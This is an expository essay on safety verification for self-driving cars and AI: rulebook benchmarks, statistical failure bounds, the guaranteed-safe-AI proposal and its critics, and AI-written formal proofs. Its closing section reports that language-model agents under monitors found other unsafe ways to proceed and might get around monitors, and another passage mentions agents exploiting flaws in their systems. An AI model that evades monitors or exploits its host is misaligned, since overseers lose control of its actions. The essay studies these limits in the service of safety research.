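Both 2020 studies used a single requirement, but drivers have to follow many, and these can conflict. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a Waymo car in Austin that swerved out of its lane to avoid a scooter rider who had fallen in front of it. A test that treated staying in the lane as equal to avoiding a collision would penalise the right decision.

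Their benchmark formalises 19 rules covering collisions, clearances, the speed limit, lane keeping, progress and comfort. It ranks them by priority in a "rulebook". To keep the ranking manageable, they sort the rules into groups and rank the groups. Users can change the order. For an ambulance on duty, for example, they could rank progress above keeping to the correct side of the road.

A rulebook may leave some rules unranked against each other. Viswanadha and colleagues, who used small rulebooks in 2021, found that it is then not always possible to tell which of two runs is worse. The error value avoids this by giving each run a single number. Each rule has a weight of 2 to the power of m, where m is the number of rules ranked below it. A run's error value is the sum of the weights of the rules it breaks.

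In a rulebook with four rules, "no collision" might rank first, another rule second, and two clearance rules joint last, with weights of 8, 4, 1 and 1. A run with a collision and one clearance violation has an error value of 8 + 1 = 9. A run that breaks every rule except the one against collisions has an error value of 4 + 1 + 1 = 6, so it counts as less serious despite breaking more rules. Breaking a rule always counts as more serious than breaking all the rules ranked below it, because its weight is greater than their combined weight. The error value does not reflect how badly a run breaks a rule, so a light bump and a high-speed crash both add 8. A separate violation score measures severity, using kinetic energy for collisions.

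The researchers tested the ranking against an existing dataset in which people had compared pairs of driving paths in 92 scenarios. The rulebook's ranking matched the overall human preference in 80.9% of comparisons. A random forest, a standard machine-learning method, reached 82.3% after training on such comparisons. The median annotator agreed with the overall preference about 84% of the time, so the rulebook, which was not trained on these data, did nearly as well as a typical person.

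Some of the remaining disagreements were substantive. In one scenario, several pedestrians walked close to the car. The rulebook ranked swerving to keep more distance above holding course, while most people wanted the car to hold its course because the pedestrians had caused the problem. A rule's exact wording also mattered. When the researchers required only the car's centre, instead of the whole car, to be on the correct side of the road, 69 of the rulebook's preferences changed. Writing Φ is therefore still difficult even when every rule is expressed mathematically.

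### Language models as scenario writers

ScenicRules comes with 227 scenarios. For the 200 common ones, a program combined manoeuvres and positions, and an algorithm picked combinations that differed as much as possible. The other 27 are near-accidents from collision reports that companies file with California's Department of Motor Vehicles. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, drafted these in Scenic from one-paragraph summaries, using a description of the syntax and a few examples. Each draft took about 30 seconds and typically needed only minor corrections by a person, mostly to positions and complicated behaviour.

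Other researchers have tried to reduce that manual work. An earlier system, ScenicNL, fed compiler errors back to the language model until its program was valid, according to *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (2026), whose own pipeline adds information from the sketches in crash reports. A compiler can catch a syntax error, but not a scene that differs from the report. In *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (2026), 17 of 20 generated scenarios fully matched their templates. The other three would still be usable as tests, but not of the intended event. Two had a road user moving in the wrong direction, and one had roadworks that should not have been there.

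Chang and colleagues ran their scenarios in a simulator with two driving agents, a simple planner that follows a given path and a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The agents broke at least one rule in 76.6% to 99.3% of runs, depending on the agent and the type of scenario. Harsh braking can count as a violation because some rules cover comfort, so these are not crash rates. The sampler was also designed to find violations, and neither agent represents a commercial self-driving car. The comparison with human preferences left out comfort and progress for lack of suitable data, so it does not support how the benchmark treats those rules.

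The error value distinguishes the agents better than the count of runs with a violation does. In near-accidents without pedestrians or cyclists, the planner broke a rule in 99.3% of runs and the learned policy in 96.5%. But on a scale where 1 means breaking every rule, the planner's average error value was 0.47 and the learned policy's was 0.25, so the planner's violations were much more serious.

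### What a search without failures establishes

All of these searches found failures. Suppose instead that 1,000 independent random runs produce none. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)^1000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.003. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 0.3%. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025), which Seshia co-wrote, uses a general form of this calculation that also works when some runs fail.

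The bound holds only if the runs are random draws from a fixed distribution, so a search with VerifAI's active samplers doesn't provide one, even if it finds no failures. The bound also applies only to the simulated system and the mix of scenes that the Scenic program defines. Vin and colleagues leave the gap between simulation and reality to future work.

A failure rate of 0.3% per scene would be far too high for a car that meets thousands of junctions a year. Lowering the bound to one in a million would require about 3 million runs without a failure. Runs in ScenicRules take about 20 seconds each, and at that speed 3 million would take almost two years on one machine.

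ScenicProver reduces the work by combining tests with proofs. In a simplified braking system, the researchers assumed that a radar and a laser sensor met their manufacturers' specifications in suitable conditions. They proved that the car's distance estimate would be accurate in those conditions. These made up 35% of the scenes, and the researchers spent all their simulation time on the rest. After eight hours they could guarantee that the simulated car kept its distance with a probability of at least 94.59%, compared with 91.55% from testing the whole system. Under the higher guarantee, the car could still fail in more than one run in 20.

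Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, argue that the whole field lacks answers to such questions, including when to stop testing, how much risk remains at that point, and how much a simulator's errors affect the result. They want to know the probability of failure in a scenario drawn at random from real operation. This is the average failure rate across scenario types, weighted by how often each type occurs. Suppose a car fails in 10% of rainy night-time junctions, which make up 1% of its driving, and in 0.1% of everything else. Its overall failure rate is about 0.2%, but giving both types equal weight in a test would produce a figure of about 5%.

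Finding more failures also doesn't always make a car safer. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60% of faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. They use a simplified model with a single fault to show that neither targeted scenarios nor ordinary driving is always the better test. If 1,000 targeted tests are spread evenly over ten types of scenario, each type gets 100. If the fault lies in a type that makes up 2% of driving, 1,000 tests from ordinary driving would cover that type only about 20 times, so targeted testing is more likely to find the fault. If that type makes up 40% of driving, ordinary driving would cover it about 400 times and is more likely to find the fault.

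The track study partly answers this. Only 2% of the random simulated cases failed. If the real car failed equally often, 23 randomly chosen track runs would have had about a 37% chance of including at least one failure. The selected runs included six failures, and their logs contained evidence of specific faults in Apollo. The simulator was clearly useful for deciding what to test in a day at the track, even without an estimate of overall risk.

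The study also compared simulation and reality case by case, which is stricter than the check Zhao and colleagues propose. They would accept a simulator if its estimated failure rate was close enough to the real one, though they acknowledge that quite different failures can produce similar rates. But Fremont and colleagues did not estimate how often a car meets a pedestrian who hesitates at a junction, and without that figure we cannot convert their results into a risk per mile or per trip.

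## The guaranteed safe AI proposal and its critics

The track study left unknown how much risk remained after testing, which the 2024 proposal would require developers to determine. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that AI systems whose failures would be dangerous need a "quantitative safety guarantee", and that tests alone cannot provide one. The proposal covers cars and aircraft as well as general AI systems that may become more capable than people. The 17 authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark. David Dalrymple and Joar Skalse led the drafting, and Seshia was one of six other "core authors". He was willing to sign the paper, but it is unclear from the text which arguments are his.

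### Three components and a number

The guarantee depends on three components. A world model describes how the AI system's actions affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks the system against both. The world model corresponds roughly to Seshia's E, the specification to Φ, and the AI system to S, but in the paper's driving example, the world model also includes the car's other components, which Seshia would count as part of S. The verifier may check each output, such as a plan, instead of the AI that produced it, in which case nobody needs to understand the AI's neural network.

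In the formal definition, the AI system is a policy π, a rule that turns everything observed and done so far into probabilities for the next action. The world model m takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. It returns a set because the modeller may not know the exact probabilities. For example, if the modeller knows only that between 1% and 5% of pedestrians step out unexpectedly, the model has to allow every rate in that range.

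The specification ψ gives each policy and world model a score, ψ(π, m), between 0 and 1. The verifier computes the score or estimates a range for it, and the system qualifies if the result lies within a permitted set. Suppose ψ is the probability of a trip without a collision, and the permitted values are 0.999999 and above. A car with a verified range of 0.9999995 to 1 qualifies, but one with a range of 0.99 to 1 does not, even though it may be just as safe, because the verifier has not ruled out values below 0.999999.

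"Guarantee" can refer to results of very different strength, such as a proof for every input or an upper bound on the probability of a violation. Where neither is available, Dalrymple and colleagues also accept an estimate of the bound that would converge with unlimited computing time. Such an estimate may still be wrong when the developer stops computing, and on their own scale they rank it below the level they say strong guarantees need.

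They grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Component | Lowest grade | Some grades in between | Highest grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: none, with assumptions left implicit in the training data | 1: a trained black-box simulator; 3: causal models that experts have fully audited; 4: models verified against the laws of physics | 5: none needed, because the specification covers every possible world |
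| Safety specification | 0: none | 2: natural language that a black-box AI interprets; 3: hand-written rules for limited properties | 7: a complete encoding of everything humans might want |
| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 3: randomised tests from a template; 4: automated search for failures; 8: a bound on what a finite search has missed | 10: a sound bound with a proof short enough for people to check |

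"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" says strong guarantees need a verifier at Level 8 or above. Random tests from a Scenic program roughly match Level 3, and VerifAI's active samplers match Level 4, so searching for counterexamples, the usual use of VerifAI, falls well short. ScenicProver comes closer to Level 8 because it bounds the failure rate after a finite number of runs.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models more generously. They cite Fremont and colleagues' 2020 work on aircraft and cars as an example of world models that engineers built by hand, an approach they place at Level 4 or 5. But Fremont and colleagues did not verify their simulators against the laws of physics, and they judged the car simulator too inaccurate for guarantees. Level 3 would be fairer, but only if experts had fully audited the simulator.

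### The proposal applied to a car

Driving is one of the paper's eight examples and the closest to Seshia's work. The specification is a rulebook like the one in ScenicRules, with a smaller set of core rules for a backup system. The world model is a set of scenarios, possibly written in Scenic, that describes other road users, the weather, the road and the rest of the car. Experts would write some parts of the model, and other parts would come from data. Runtime monitors activate the backup system when the world model's assumptions fail.

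In the earlier example of a pedestrian who hesitates at a junction, the rulebook would rank avoiding the pedestrian above making progress. The world model would have to describe how often pedestrians hesitate, for how long, and how well the sensors detect them. The verifier would have to show that the probability of a collision stays below the permitted limit across all such encounters. If the car met something outside its scenarios, such as a flooded road, the backup system would have to follow only the core rules, perhaps by stopping without hitting anything.

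The paper doesn't name a verifier for this example or for any of the other seven. The nearest candidate in Seshia's work is ScenicProver, which has bounded the failure rate only of a simplified, simulated car.

### From cars to general AI

Φ is much harder to write for general AI. Seshia avoided defining "pedestrian" by requiring the car not to hit anything. A chatbot that gives advice has no such simple physical requirement, because whether the advice does harm depends on who follows it and what happens next.

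An appendix to the paper offers a causal definition of harm as a starting point. An event causes harm if its outcome is worse than some default and a different event would have led to a better outcome. Suppose outcomes for a patient run from 0 to 1, with a default of 0.7. If an AI doctor prescribes a drug that leads to 0.4 when another would have led to 0.8, the prescription caused harm. It would not count as harm if every available treatment would have led to 0.4. Someone would have to choose the default for each situation, and the authors describe applying the definition in a complex world model as "to put it mildly, a challenge".

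The other addition is a requirement that developers show that systems above some threshold of risk or capability are safe, as the makers of aircraft and medical devices already do. The paper does not set the threshold. It compares AI with bridges. In the 1870s, about a quarter of bridges collapsed within a decade, and better engineering theory later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. This is a good argument for understanding a system before relying on it, but bridge builders made this improvement without formal proofs of safety.

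Much of the proposal fits Seshia's earlier caution about proof. It accepts bounds on probability, calls for monitors and backup systems, and recommends continuing with tests that take less effort. Its requirement that the world model cover all future effects relevant to the specification fits less well. The paper names the 2022 version of Seshia's own article as a central example of guaranteed safe AI, yet that article acknowledges that for many AI systems, nobody can specify the environment in advance. If developers bear the burden of proof, such an environment may be a reason not to deploy the system at all, rather than just to add checks during operation.

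### Objections and replies

*Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that a proof applies to a system of symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. This guaranteed that bugs would not make the program fail, but not that the rover would land safely. According to one analysis cited in the essay, software accounts for about 20% of the risk in Mars missions, so even perfect code would leave most of the risk.

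Dalrymple and colleagues accept that their guarantees hold only relative to a world model, and propose including the model's unreliability in the calculation. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that is provably safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n.

This is sound, but it requires an extremely reliable model. If ε is one in a thousand, the guarantee falls to 37% after 1,000 steps. A car that makes ten decisions a second takes 36,000 steps in an hour. A 99% guarantee of safety over that hour would require an ε of no more than about one in 3.6 million. Engineers would have to justify that figure with evidence about the real world, which the proof can't provide.

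Living things are especially hard to model. The essay notes that in 2022 researchers could simulate one deliberately simple cell for 20 minutes, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells and a virus may affect it for years. Even a perfect simulator would need detailed data about the body's initial state. The 2024 paper acknowledges this problem in a footnote and suggests inferring the missing facts from observations, with conservative allowances for uncertainty.

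For human behaviour, the paper suggests listing everything a person might do and having the verifier check each possibility, so that nobody has to predict what people will do. But if the list includes every possible movement, the difficulty from the braking example returns, and a shorter list may leave out something a person actually does.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, accurate world models must be possible. This argument is weaker than it sounds because a dangerous AI needs only one plan that works and can correct mistakes along the way, while a guarantee has to cover everything the system might do. People might also be unable to audit the AI's own world model.

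The proponents' better reply is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes those assumptions explicit so that regulators can challenge them. That is a good reason to build world models, even if none proves accurate enough for a strong guarantee.

The essay also asks why, if such guarantees are practical, nobody has produced them for existing machines, for example by proving that a drone cannot crash or that a DNA synthesiser cannot make smallpox. Desai and colleagues' surveillance drone is only a partial exception, because the proof of its switching logic holds only if the software runs on time.

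For DNA, the paper makes two proposals, one much harder than the other. The easier one is a synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. It could compare each order with a list of those pathogens, on hardware that nobody can bypass, without simulating a human body. The harder one is an AI that verifies, for any sequence, that the risk of harmful use is below a set limit. The essay's objection is strong against the harder proposal but mostly doesn't apply to the easier one. However, a list would not stop someone from making a dangerous pathogen that isn't on it.

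Even a valid proof is useful only if it describes the machine someone is using. The paper notes that attackers have already broken into formally verified systems through their hardware, and it proposes hardware with proofs down to the physical level and a way to reveal tampering. This might work for a DNA synthesiser that inspectors can examine. It's harder for a chatbot, because users would need to confirm that the company's servers were running the verified system.

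### Proofs written by AI

The essay accepted that AI would help with proofs but expected little help with modelling and specification until superintelligence arrived. A commenter on the essay, apparently Tegmark's co-author Steve Omohundro, wrote that several experts expected AI to prove theorems at PhD level by 2026. The commenter predicted that this would "open the floodgates" to safety applications.

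AI has since made rapid progress on proofs about software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported in October that its model Claude, in a collaboration with the company Theorem, had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). They cover 239 entry points, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), an average of about 750,000 lines per entry point.

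The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software with fuzz harnesses, small programs that feed a library many unusual inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude's proofs cover every input smaller than 64 MB instead of a sample. *Pre-QED* (2026), which calls the method OSS-Verify, explains that for each of these inputs, the program must end normally without a memory-safety violation or a failed assertion. Testing could never establish this because there are more than 10 to the power 150 million such inputs.

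The result still doesn't prove that the libraries are secure, because it covers only the calls that the harness makes, on a mathematical model of a simple computer. It also doesn't require correct output, so an image library that turned every picture into a blank square could pass if the harness did not check the picture. *Pre-QED* questions whether harnesses written for testing are a good basis for verification.

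AI agents have also verified an entire operating-system kernel. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes a proof about xv6, a small system used in teaching. The kernel has 6,657 lines of code, and the proof has 1.6 million, about 240 per line of code. The project took 102 days and found 11 bugs in xv6. It also found a bug in the formal model of the processor, a model the proof relies on. This supports the critics' main point, because a proof checker can confirm that every step is valid even when the model doesn't match the real machine.

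Since software checks the proofs, people can concentrate on what the proofs are meant to show. In *Formal Verification of an Out-of-Order Multiprocessor against an In-Order Weak-Memory ISA* (2026), AI agents wrote most of the proof that a processor design was correct. The agents could change intermediate steps freely but needed human approval to change the specification or the agreed design. The researchers also reviewed about 500 lines of definitions by hand.

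These results make the verifier look much more achievable for software. They fit the paper's software examples, where the world model may need to describe only the possible inputs and what an attacker can do. But they don't show how an AI system will behave. For example, nobody has proved that Claude, which wrote the proofs for the 123 libraries, is safe.

Verified software can still limit the damage an AI system could do. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance, partly because AI agents might exploit flaws in the systems they run on. It adds that verification cannot eliminate all risks. For example, a proof might show that an agent can never open files outside its own folder, but not that the emails it sends are honest.

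The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), Dalrymple's institution at the time of the 2024 paper, funds further work in this area. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis* divides the programme between developing long-term foundations for AI-assisted formal methods and applying current tools to real problems.

### Guarantees for language-model agents

Agents built on language models choose their own actions, such as searching a database or sending a payment. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safe behaviour in these agents. They treat a plan as a sequence of actions and ask whether it satisfies a temporal-logic requirement, such as logging in before accessing data. They found no system with a formally grounded safety guarantee for a whole task. A developer required to provide such a guarantee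 for a general-purpose agent would therefore have no established method.

Specification was the main bottleneck. On one benchmark, language models translated ordinary language into a formal planning language with the correct meaning only 24.8% to 34.2% of the time. When the translation is wrong, even a correct verifier can approve a plan that violates the intended requirement. For example, if an agent must log in before reading a patient's records, but the translation requires only that it log in at some point, a plan that reads the records first and logs in later would pass.

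Monitoring agents as they work is the most mature approach. It reduced unsafe actions by 65.37% in one study of household agents, but its guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences. In a study of agents that carry out transactions, monitors blocked 94% of unsafe actions. But in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe ways to proceed.

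The surveillance drone could switch to a controller that kept it safe, but an agent halfway through a set of payments may have no similar fallback. Blocking one payment doesn't undo the earlier ones or give the agent a safe way to finish.

All these figures are uncertain. Dantas and colleagues gave seven of their nine main findings the lowest certainty rating, because each relied on one or two studies in narrow settings. The studies go back to 2022, so some tested much weaker models than today's. Newer models may translate requirements more accurately, but they may also be better at finding ways around a monitor.
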